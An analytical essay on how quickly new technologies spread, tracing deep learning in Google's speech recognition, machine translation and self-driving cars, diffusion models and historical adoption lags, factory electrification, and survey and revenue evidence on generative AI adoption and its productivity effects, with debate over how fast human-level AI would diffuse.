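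They might have managed the smaller Toronto experiment. TIMIT has only about three hours of training speech. A pass through it with a network like the best one of 2009 would have taken the Cray about ten hours, and a few dozen passes would have taken weeks. So the slow-motion demonstration that McCarthy asked for when Moravec blamed slow computers was just about possible. But somebody would have had to reserve a supercomputer for weeks to test one design, without knowing which design to test. Mohamed and colleagues compared many designs, and a pass took 13 minutes on their graphics processor.

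#### Graphics processors

Hinton and colleagues estimate that graphics processors made training 10 to 100 times faster. Vanhoucke says Google's early experiment of summer 2011 would have taken a year on an ordinary processor. For the final system, one pass through the nearly 6,000 hours of speech took 321 hours on one graphics processor, and the training schedule that Jaitly and colleagues give adds up to about 80 days. By the same rule, the whole run took roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which an H100 could do in under an hour at its rated speed and the Cray in about 36 years.

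Nvidia made its graphics processors much easier to program for scientific work in 2007, and the Toronto result came two years later, which suggests that the hardware overhang was short. It may have been longer for a company like Google, which already had huge clusters of ordinary processors. By 2012 its engineers had found a way to train deep networks on those clusters, but Vanhoucke recalls that nobody was seriously looking at parallel methods in 2011. For several years before that, Google may have had enough hardware to train deep networks but no reason to think it worthwhile.

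#### Training methods

The new training method that started the revival turned out to matter least. Deep networks were hard to train because a bad choice of starting parameters could leave some layers learning far faster than others. The Toronto group's answer was pretraining. They first trained each layer in turn to model the structure of the sound, without telling it which speech sounds were present, and only then trained the whole network to recognise states. (Language models' pretraining, on predicting text, is a different procedure.)

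On Switchboard, pretraining lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. Researchers found that, with plenty of labelled speech, they could get most of this benefit by carefully choosing the size of the random starting parameters. By 2013 Vanhoucke called pretraining, the Toronto group's technique, "essentially irrelevant", though he also called it the spark, because its early success persuaded researchers to try neural networks again.

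#### Data

More speech helped both methods. Mixtures trained on 2,000 hours of conversation had an error rate of 18.6 percent on Switchboard, about the same as the deep network trained on 309 hours. The mixtures therefore needed about six and a half times as much speech to match the deep network, and would have needed somewhat more if they had not also adapted to each speaker and processed the recordings several times. In the Bing experiments, switching from mixtures to the deep network raised the share of correct sentences from 63.8 to 69.6 percent, and doubling the labelled speech from 24 to 48 hours raised it further to 71.7 percent.

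Google got its thousands of hours of speech from people who used voice search and voice typing on their phones. Nobody had transcribed most of it, so Google's existing recognizer did, and the engineers kept the transcripts with the highest confidence scores. The existing recognizer also matched each slice of audio to a state, and the network learned from those labels. A company without a working recognizer and millions of users would have found it much harder to train the better one.

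Neither hardware nor algorithms alone explains this history well. Google trained its mixture models on far more speech than its deep network, yet they made 30 percent more errors, which suggests that compute and data were not enough. It's also hard to identify a single missing idea, because combining neural networks with hidden Markov models was twenty years old and pretraining proved unnecessary. Depth was the important algorithmic change, and researchers had long suspected that it would help. Compute was the main bottleneck until the mid-2000s, and doubt was probably the main one for a few years after that. Moravec's argument that cheap computing lets people try more designs fits this history better than his stronger claim that computing power determines when a breakthrough comes.

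### Why the launch was quick

The twenty years of waiting came before deep learning produced a good result in speech recognition. Once Google had one, it took only about a year to bring it to smartphones, mostly because of what the company had already built.

Engineers could change one component without changing the others. Vanhoucke said it was a surprise "that we could do so much better by just changing the model", as ETCentric's *Google Improves Voice Recognition with Neural Algorithms* (2013) reports. Users had nothing new to learn, since they pressed the same button and spoke as before.

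Recognition also ran on Google's servers, so the phone only had to record sound and display text. Gizmodo's *How Google Makes Android Understand You* describes how Google split up each recording and sent it to eight computers. A straightforward version of the networks needed 1.6 seconds of computing for each second of speech, too slow for conversation. Storing the parameters less precisely and using faster processor instructions reduced this to 0.21 seconds, so one processor could keep up with almost five people talking at once. Even without this speedup, the load was small. A network of Google's size does about 10^10 FLOP for each second of speech, a hundred-thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain.

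The third advantage was the installed base, meaning the devices, accounts and software already in use through which a company can deliver an improvement. Hundreds of millions of people owned smartphones with microphones and data connections. Google had also run a search engine for over a decade, and its speech team could use the logs of typed searches (Roush, *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity*, 2011).

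Even so, phones already in use don't all update at once. Google presented the new recognizer as part of Jelly Bean, which ran on only about 2 percent of active Android devices in October 2012, by Google's count, and took another year to reach half. Because speech recognition ran on Google's servers, Google could have given older phones the better model too. But if it limited the improvement to Jelly Bean, most Android owners waited at least a year longer than the launch date suggests.

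Mistakes were also easy to correct, since a person who saw a wrong word on the screen could say it again or type it. This mattered because the new recognizer still got about one word in eight wrong. If errors are independent, it got a five-word search entirely right 52 percent of the time, up from 42 percent with the old system. A product that failed on about half of its attempts would be useless in most other settings.

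Finally, nobody kept the method secret. "We decided early on not to make money out of this", Hinton told Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*. He wanted it to "infect everybody". His students took it to three competing companies within two summers. The developers of today's leading language models guard their methods much more closely, so this case is probably a poor guide to how fast the next breakthrough would spread between companies.

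### Who used it

Phone owners could dictate messages in 2012, but they didn't necessarily do so. Vanhoucke thought the better recognizer was changing how people behaved. In a 2014 survey of American smartphone users that Google commissioned, 55 percent of teenagers and 41 percent of adults said they used voice search more than once a day. Teenagers mostly used it to call people, and adults to ask for directions or dictate texts.

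Those figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the results, and they exclude everyone without a smartphone. The Pew Research Center, which has no such interest, found in 2017 that 46 percent of American adults used voice assistants, and 42 percent used them on a phone. More than half of the users said a major reason was that they could keep their hands free. Among non-users, the most common major reason was lack of interest.

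Use also grew more slowly than enthusiasts expected. In 2014 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, predicted that within five years at least half of all searches would use speech or images. Marketers left out images and repeated this as a forecast that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020, often crediting the research firm comScore. In 2016 Google said that voice accounted for 20 percent of searches in its mobile app and on Android devices in the United States. That figure excludes computers, where people rarely search by voice. No large search company has since reported a share near half.

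Accuracy can't fully explain this, because it kept improving throughout. Speaking is awkward in an office or on a train, and typing two words into a search box is already easy. McCarthy observed in 2007 that people went back to the keyboard, and for many tasks they still did after the recognizers became good. The improvement arrived in a year, but it mostly led people to use voice when their hands were busy or their keyboards were small.

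### A faster case and a slower one

Deep learning also spread quickly in machine translation, which suggests that speech recognition wasn't a lucky exception. In September 2014 Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google published a neural network that translated whole sentences, and a group in Montreal published a similar one the same month. Two years later, in September 2016, Google switched its Chinese-to-English translations, about 18 million a day, to a neural system. By November it had done the same for eight languages, which accounted for more than a third of the requests to Google Translate. In Google's tests, human raters found about 60 percent fewer errors in the neural system's translations than in the old system's.

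This time Google replaced the whole translation engine, not just one component. The lag was still only two years, so replacing a single component can't be essential to a quick rollout. It was enough that users could keep pasting text into the same box and getting text back. As with speech, Google ran the system on its own servers and already had hundreds of millions of users, and most mistakes did little harm. But translation users often can't spot the mistakes, because they don't know the other language. Google launched anyway, probably because its old system had the same weakness and made more errors.

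Self-driving cars took much longer to reach the public. Google began its project in 2009, the year of the Toronto experiment. In September 2012, two months after Jelly Bean, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. He was right in a narrow sense, since selected volunteers in Phoenix began riding in 2017 with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, didn't open driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020.

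In February 2026 Waymo reported about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is a substantial business but a tiny part of road traffic. Its cars have driven 200 million miles in total, a distance Americans together drive in about half an hour.

Much of this delay was time spent finishing the invention. A car that can drive on an ordinary afternoon in good weather makes an impressive demonstration, but it can't replace a human driver until it can also handle fog, roadworks and a child running after a ball. In the United States, about one person dies in a crash for every 80 million miles driven, so a company has to drive an enormous distance to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers. Google's speech recognizer, by contrast, was ready to sell while it still made one error in every eight words.

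After 2020, however, Waymo had a working service, but it still spread slowly because the company had to buy and equip each car, build depots, map each city and satisfy regulators. One accident can also stop a company. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, abandoned the robotaxi business about a year later.

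### What human-level AI would share with each

| | Speech recognition | Machine translation | Self-driving cars | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do users already own the device? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for work done on a computer |
| Does it replace an existing system? | Yes, one component | Yes, the whole engine | Partly: the roads stay, the cars change | Rarely: it mostly takes over work from people |
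| How much computing does each user need? | About 10^10 FLOP per second | A short burst for each request | One computer in each car | Perhaps 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Does the user notice an error? | Usually at once | Often not | At once, but possibly too late | Often not |
| What does an error cost? | Repeating or typing a word | Usually little | Possibly a life | Anything from a retyped word to a life |

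Human-level AI would reach people the same way as the two fast cases. It would run in data centers, and people would use it through phones, computers and accounts they already have, so nobody would need to build the equivalent of a fleet of cars before it could write a report or analyse a contract. But it would be more expensive to run. On Carlsmith's central estimate, each system would need as much computing as 100,000 people dictating at once, so the developer couldn't simply switch it on for everyone, as Google did with speech recognition.

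It is less clear whether a firm could replace an employee with a human-level system as easily as it can replace one acoustic model with another. The system could use the same email, documents and video calls as a remote employee, so the firm could add it without changing its software. But the firm would also have to decide who is responsible for the system's work, who checks that work and what the system may see, which it doesn't have to do for a new acoustic model.

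A breakthrough would spread quickly to jobs where people can catch and fix errors, and slowly to jobs where errors are dangerous. Drafting an advertisement is like dictation, because the customer reads the result and fixes it. Prescribing drugs or running a power station is like driving, because a mistake can cause serious harm. Long unsupervised projects may also be slow cases, even if no single mistake is dangerous, because nobody is there to correct errors along the way. If each step failed as often as Google's 2012 recognizer got a word wrong, a job of fifty steps that all had to be right would succeed about once in 700 attempts.

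## How fast people and firms take up a new technology

Google chose when to put its new speech recognizer on Android phones but could not control how much people used it, and voice search never came near the share of searches that marketers had forecast. Economists and marketing researchers have measured how people and firms took up hundreds of earlier products and machines, which gives a baseline for judging the spread of AI.

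### Why adoption follows an S-curve

The share of people who use a successful new product usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. Plotted against time, it looks like a stretched letter S. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this shape to the spread of hybrid corn among farmers in the American Midwest, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

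The best-known explanation of the shape is a model that Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published in 1969. He assumed that some people take up a product on their own initiative, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and that others copy people who already have it:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, and t is the time in years. The remaining share is 1 − F. Members of that group adopt at a yearly rate of p on their own initiative, plus qF by imitation, which grows as more of their neighbours and colleagues have the product. Early on, there is hardly anyone to copy. Near the end, there is hardly anyone left to do the copying. Growth is fastest in between. Starting from no users, the solution is

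F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. The averages usually quoted from it are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, 3 percent of eventual users adopt the product per year at the start, and the rate peaks at 11 percent per year after about six years. A tenth of eventual users have the product after 2.3 years, half after about 6.5 years and 90 percent after about 12.

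Most products differ from the average, and the timing is sensitive to both p and q. Typical values run from 0.01 to 0.03 for p and from 0.3 to 0.5 for q. Adoption reaches the halfway point in 11 years at the lowest of these values and in five and a half years at the highest.

A bigger problem for forecasting before a launch is that F is a share of *eventual* users, and nobody knows at the start how many there will be. Curves with very different ceilings look alike in their first few years. The basic model also leaves out falling prices, improving quality and people who stop using the product, and it counts someone who tries a product once the same as someone who uses it all day. The averages probably make adoption look faster and more certain than it is, because researchers mostly fit these curves to products that caught on.

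The same S-shaped curve can appear without any imitation. Suppose a product's price falls steadily and people buy it as soon as they can afford it. Few people are rich and few are very poor, so total sales rise slowly, then quickly as the price passes through middle incomes, then slowly again. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2004), in *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, compared published estimates of the ratio q/p and found it higher where incomes were more unequal. So some of what the model counts as imitation may be people waiting for a lower price. A product that is free from the first day doesn't have this source of delay.

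### How long technologies took to cross the world

The Bass model measures time from when a product goes on sale. Economic historians often measure from the invention and ask when a technology reached each country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) did this for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology, on average, 45 years after its invention.

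Records of a technology's first use in a country are often missing, so in a 2008 draft Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth, which is steep when a technology is new and flattens as it ages. For steam and motor ships, they estimated adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Measured from 1788, when an American inventor patented a steamboat, these lags range from 25 to 171 years.

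The draft also reports that a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention. This trend was about as strong before 1950 as after it, so computers and globalisation can't have started it. Fink and colleagues, who work at the World Intellectual Property Organization, have since extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. A selection of their estimates shows how much it varies:

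| Technology | Year the clock starts | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues say the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match their own estimates, which include only two technologies from this century, 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. It is closer to the average for all the technologies invented since 1950.

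Some of the fall comes from how they choose each technology's starting date. They date solar power from a laboratory cell at Bell Labs and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but they date 4G from when a company in Norway began selling the service, after most of the development was over. They also measure 4G by how many people live within reach of a network, not by how many use it. And since their data end in 2023, they could not record a lag of more than 14 years in any country for a technology that began in 2009.

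Even so, the decline in adoption lags is too long and steady to be only an effect of measurement. The fitted trend for all 31 technologies implies a typical lag of about eight years for something invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fitting only the three generations of mobile network invented since 1990 gives a lag of under two years. The lag for AI software could fall anywhere in that range, since it needs no mobile masts but does need data centers.

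A country can have telephones for decades before most of its businesses can rely on them, so a technology's arrival is a poor measure of how widely it is used. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. Fink and colleagues put average intensity of use in developing economies at 53 percent of that in advanced ones, although the gap has disappeared for mobile networks.

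### Why factories took decades to gain from electricity

The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, described a similar delay within the richest country, the United States. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent. David was writing when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little, and he remarked that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos.

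A steam-powered factory had one large engine. It turned long shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts down to the machines. According to History News Network, this arrangement determined the design of the rest of the building. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to shorten the shafts, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Managers had to place machines according to the power they needed rather than the order of the work.

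The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor. They kept the shafts, belts and building, and gained little. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own small motor. A factory could then arrange its machines on one floor in the order of the work, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. He concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the greater output manufacturers got from the same workers and equipment.

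Factory owners had a sound reason to delay switching from steam to electricity. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David blames the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose, as an invented example, that an existing steam factory spends $10 a unit on wages, fuel and materials. A new electric factory would spend $8, plus $3 a unit to pay for its building and machines. Someone building a factory from scratch would choose electricity, because a new steam factory would cost about $13 a unit and an electric one $11. But the owner of the old factory has already paid for it, so he compares $10 with $11 and keeps using steam. He will switch when the old plant wears out or when the full cost of a new electric one falls below $10. Until then, electricity spreads mainly through new factories.

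Unit drive also needed things that no single owner could supply, such as cheap power from a large grid, architects who could design the new buildings, and managers who had learned to organise work in them. Each of these was worth developing only once enough factories wanted it. When they were all in place, the effect was large, and productivity growth sped up in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing.

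Electricity probably doesn't explain all of the productivity growth of the 1920s, and David and Wright avoid a purely technological explanation in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. For example, wages had risen after the First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe, which gave manufacturers more reason to save labour. The gains from the computers that prompted David's comparison did eventually appear in the statistics, when American productivity growth roughly doubled between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Economists remember these two cases because large gains eventually came, so the cases show that a long delay can precede a large gain, but not how often that happens.

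### How many people use AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company reported 100 million weekly users a year later, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026, or about one person in nine worldwide.

The best American figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in each round. The economists who run its AI questions first found that nearly 40 percent of these adults had used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20 percent after three, the earliest point anyone could measure. In the published study, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) put use at 45 percent in late 2024 and confirmed that generative AI had spread faster than the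 internet or the personal computer. People also took it up faster at work than they had the computer.

AI spread faster than personal computers and the internet did, but the comparison favors AI because both were already widespread when it arrived. A computer in the early 1980s cost weeks of wages, and getting online in the 1990s meant buying a computer first. ChatGPT was free and ran on machines people already owned, much as Google's recognizer did.

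Use has kept growing. It reached 54.6 percent in 2025, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, and 62 percent in May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Setting these figures beside the Bass model gives a surprising result:

| Date | Survey | Average Bass curve from ChatGPT's release | Average Bass curve from 45% in August 2024 |
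|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 45% | 7% | 45% |
| August 2025 | 55% | 13% | 56% |
| May 2026 | 62% | 19% | 64% |

Generative AI has spread much faster since its release than an average product would have. The unusually fast growth came in the first 21 months, when tens of millions of people could try a much-discussed product for free. Since August 2024, it has gained users almost exactly as fast as an average product would from the same starting point. These figures show no sign that individuals are still adopting AI unusually fast, though three observations are too few to establish a curve, and the calculation assumes that every working-age adult will eventually use AI.

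Whether someone uses AI at all is also a weak measure of adoption. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90 percent of users do so every week, but only about a quarter do so every day. Of the three surveys the lab follows, two show use at work rising towards 50 percent of workers, while the third shows a recent fall.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, and asked which ones the worker did and which of those AI helped with. More than 20 percent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent used it in only one out of six. AI use did not pass 70 percent for any individual task. The researchers call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

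Shallow use is hard to explain by the technology alone, because people doing the same task differ so much in their use of AI. If AI can help one analyst interpret data, it can presumably help another. Scores that predict which work AI can do explained 5 to 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerks and administrators used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. People with a lot of freedom in how they work used it more.

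Bick and colleagues suspect that workers must first put effort into learning how to get anything useful out of AI, which is worthwhile only if some task clearly benefits. After that, trying it on other tasks takes little effort. This fits their finding that workers with more experience use AI for more tasks, and that people whose jobs include one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. Enthusiasm would also explain some of this pattern, since enthusiasts start early and try everything. But factors that push people into using AI at work also predict that they will use it at home, which is harder to explain by enthusiasm. If the learning account is right, workers will keep expanding their use of AI for years even if the models stop improving.

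### What firms use and what they pay

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and adoption by that measure grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. It then widened the question to cover any business function, so joining the two series would show a jump caused by the new wording rather than by faster adoption. On the wider question, about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*), and 22 percent did by July 2026 (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*).

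The share of firms using AI rose four points in about seven months, slightly less than the roughly five points the average Bass curve would have added. If firms now kept to that curve, half would be using AI by early 2029. This assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI, but some, such as small roofing companies, may never see the need.

Around the time 18 percent of firms said they used AI, 41 percent of workers said they did. The gap is even more surprising because, as Conor Gowder of the innovation-policy group SSTI points out, the Census question for firms covers more kinds of AI, including older machine learning and voice recognition, while workers were asked only about generative tools. Differences in firm size probably explain most of the gap. If a town has one firm with 91 employees and nine one-person firms, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use it but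 up to 91 percent of workers do. Some employees also use chatbots that their employers haven't bought and may not know about.

Customers are willing to pay for AI. Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, citing one unnamed source. If that is right, the rate doubled about every three months for a year and a half, growth that few companies of any size have matched.

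Revenue is better evidence than a survey answer, since a firm that pays a large bill every month presumably thinks it is getting something of value. But revenue measures spending, and some of that spending is on experiments that customers will later drop. Sixty-five billion dollars in revenue is also only about 0.2 percent of annual US output, and much of it comes from abroad.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, on net, only 4 percent of firms in an international survey expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. If those expectations hold, most growth in AI use would have to come from firms that already use it using it more.

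### Why wide use has had small effects

So far, generative AI has had much smaller effects than one would expect from the number of people who use it. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that in late 2024, 27 percent of employed people had used it for work in the previous week, and 10 percent had used it every workday. It assisted with 1 to 7 percent of all working hours. Workers estimated that it saved time equal to 1.4 percent of all hours worked. In a 40-hour week, that is about two hours for each person who used it, or 34 minutes when averaged over all workers.

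If every minute saved had gone into extra work of the same value, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. American productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons, so even the full gain would have been hard to detect. Some of the saved time surely went into longer breaks or polishing work that was already good enough.

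In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed business leaders in several countries. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, whereas employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent. According to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so most of the three years it covers came before the models that have brought Anthropic most of its revenue.

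*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, covers the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect of AI on their company's operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Profit is an imperfect measure of benefit, though. If every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, so profits may not rise. New agents may also cost more at first than they save.

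Programming is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record what they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

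Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If coding takes a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes it k times as fast while everything else stays the same, then output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

A 180 percent increase means k = 2.8. Releases rise by 30 percent if s is 0.36, so the two results are consistent if coding was a little over a third of the work. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. This is only a rough guide, because more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding. A company that wants a larger increase has to speed up reviewing and testing too, or reorganise the work so that it needs less of them. A programmer with an AI assistant and an unchanged review process is much like a factory that uses an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

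The flat downloads suggest a limit outside the firm. Users have limited time for new apps, and a thirty percent larger supply doesn't give them more time. Reorganising the software company wouldn't change this, though the company might find other uses for its programmers.

Use of AI can therefore spread quickly while its effects on productivity come slowly. A person can become a user in a minute, for free, by asking a chatbot for a recipe. A firm becomes more productive only when AI does a substantial part of its work, the stages before and after can keep up, and customers want the additional output. The first condition depends on workers learning what the tool is good for. The other two depend on managers, who have to change procedures while the business keeps running, and whose existing procedures still work, as the steam factories did.

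Economists can't yet tell whether large gains from AI are still to come or whether current AI offers only modest ones, because either would fit the 2026 survey results. The history of factory electrification supports the first explanation, but people selling a disappointing technology could make the same argument, and nobody could disprove it for a decade or more. A better test would compare firms that have rebuilt a whole process around AI with similar firms that have only handed out chatbot accounts, since the factories that pulled ahead in the 1920s were the ones that had been rebuilt.

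## Would human-level AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Managers, architects and engineers took decades to plan the new factories that made electric motors worthwhile. A human-level AI system could do much of the work of adopting it itself. It could study how a firm operates, write the software that connects it to the firm's records, and explain the changes to the staff. Whether it would spread faster than earlier technologies depends on how much of the usual delay comes from this kind of work.

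### Patel: easier than hiring a person

People who think highly of today's models often say firms use them little outside programming because new technology always spreads slowly. In December 2025 Patel called this explanation "cope". He thinks the reason is that the models can't do most jobs.

Patel compares AI with a new employee. Firms hire people all the time, even though it's hard to tell a good applicant from a bad one and a bad choice is expensive. A human-level system would be less trouble because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Once the firm found a copy that did a job well, it could start as many more as it wanted. Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants quickly find a place in an unfamiliar economy, and that a human-level system could do whatever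 they do.

An immigrant programmer can be useful within weeks, but an immigrant surgeon, however skilled, usually has to pass local examinations and often has to repeat years of training. Unlike the surgeon, an AI system can't hold a licence or answer for its mistakes in court, so the firm that uses it or the company that sells it has to take responsibility.

Copying a proven worker is an advantage, but it makes the first check more important, because a rare fault in an AI system would be present in all ten thousand copies, whereas one bad employee does limited damage. A careful firm would test the system for longer than it tests an applicant, and test it again whenever the developer replaced the model. Even so, six months of testing would take little effort compared with making ten thousand separate hiring decisions.

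Patel's evidence from revenue is weaker. He notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, far more than AI companies do, and concludes that the models must be much less capable than people. But revenue depends on price as well as the amount of work done. If AI systems did all the world's knowledge work at a hundredth of the human price, their developers would earn only hundreds of billions.

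### Amodei: fast but not instant

Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that diffusion takes time even when a product works. He said individual enthusiasts and young startups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before large companies do. Yet it is very easy to set up, and a programmer at a large food company should be able to start using it just as soon.

At a large firm, legal, security and compliance staff have to approve the tool, and somebody has to give every programmer access. Senior managers who don't follow AI closely have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million for 3,000 developers. That is nearly $17,000 each, so their questions are reasonable. They then have to explain to managers two levels below them how the developers will start using it. Somebody also has to do fiddly technical work, such as changing security permissions or telling Claude to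 rewrite an old program that checks software before release.

Amodei said many large firms wanted the product so much that they were taking shortcuts through these procedures. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but he thinks it could take one or two years, and conceivably five, for human-level systems to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. Patel accepted that there would be a slight slowdown, and both agreed that human-level AI didn't exist yet, so they disagree less about diffusion than it first seems.

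Amodei sells Claude Code, so he has a reason to blame slow customers instead of the product, but his spending plans suggest that he believes what he says. Anthropic has to order data centers a year or two in advance. He said the company would go bankrupt if it bought enough for revenue to keep growing tenfold a year and that growth came a year late, so he orders less. Someone sure that firms would adopt human-level AI immediately might take the risk, although doubt about when the technology will arrive would also justify his caution.

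Some of the delays he describes come from missing abilities, as Patel would expect. A human-level system could notice for itself that the old program needed rewriting and prepare the documents for the security review, but the firm would still have to approve them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: decades, as with electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much longer delay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. It takes time to invent a method, build products with it, get people to use them and reorganise institutions around them, and faster invention doesn't remove the later delays. Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects.

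One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is safety. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, for example by predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers. They think this is largely because it is hard to predict how a complicated model will behave outside its tests. Their example is a tool from Epic, a hospital-software company, for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that the doctor suspected sepsis.

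This example only weakly supports the conclusion, because hospitals used the tool even though it couldn't do its job. A case where hospitals rejected a system that made fewer mistakes than doctors in ordinary use would be better evidence that safety concerns slow the spread of capable AI.

Their other main reason is that organisations change slowly. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, and firms may not want to share sensitive data, so developers may have to learn each industry's work separately. *AI is not normal technology* objects that search engines, social media and smartphones are better comparisons than electricity, and that they became popular in years, not decades. This is a fair point about products people can start using on their own, but it is less convincing about hospitals or banks, because smartphones didn't require them to change who was responsible for a diagnosis or a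 loan.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a further disagreement over whether AI improves mainly inside laboratories or through feedback from practical use. If developers need that feedback, slow adoption would also delay the invention of human-level AI.

### How to tell delay from missing ability

Suppose a model is able to do a share c of some kind of work, and firms let it do a share a of what it is able to do. It then does c × a of the work. If it does 10 percent, it may be able to do only that much, with every firm using it fully. Or it may be able to do 50 percent, with firms using a fifth of its ability. Three comparisons help to separate these cases:

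| Comparison | Sign of missing ability | Sign of slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in firms with few barriers and many | Little use in either | Much more use where there are few barriers |
| Tasks where errors are cheap and costly | Firms avoid costly tasks on which the model does worse than people | Firms avoid costly tasks even where it does better |
| Before and after an upgrade | Use jumps when the better model arrives | Use hardly changes at first, then rises slowly |

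If startups hand over 40 percent of a kind of work to an AI model and the average firm hands over 10 percent, the model can apparently do at least 40 percent of it. Slow adoption would then explain the fourfold difference, provided the startups' work isn't easier.

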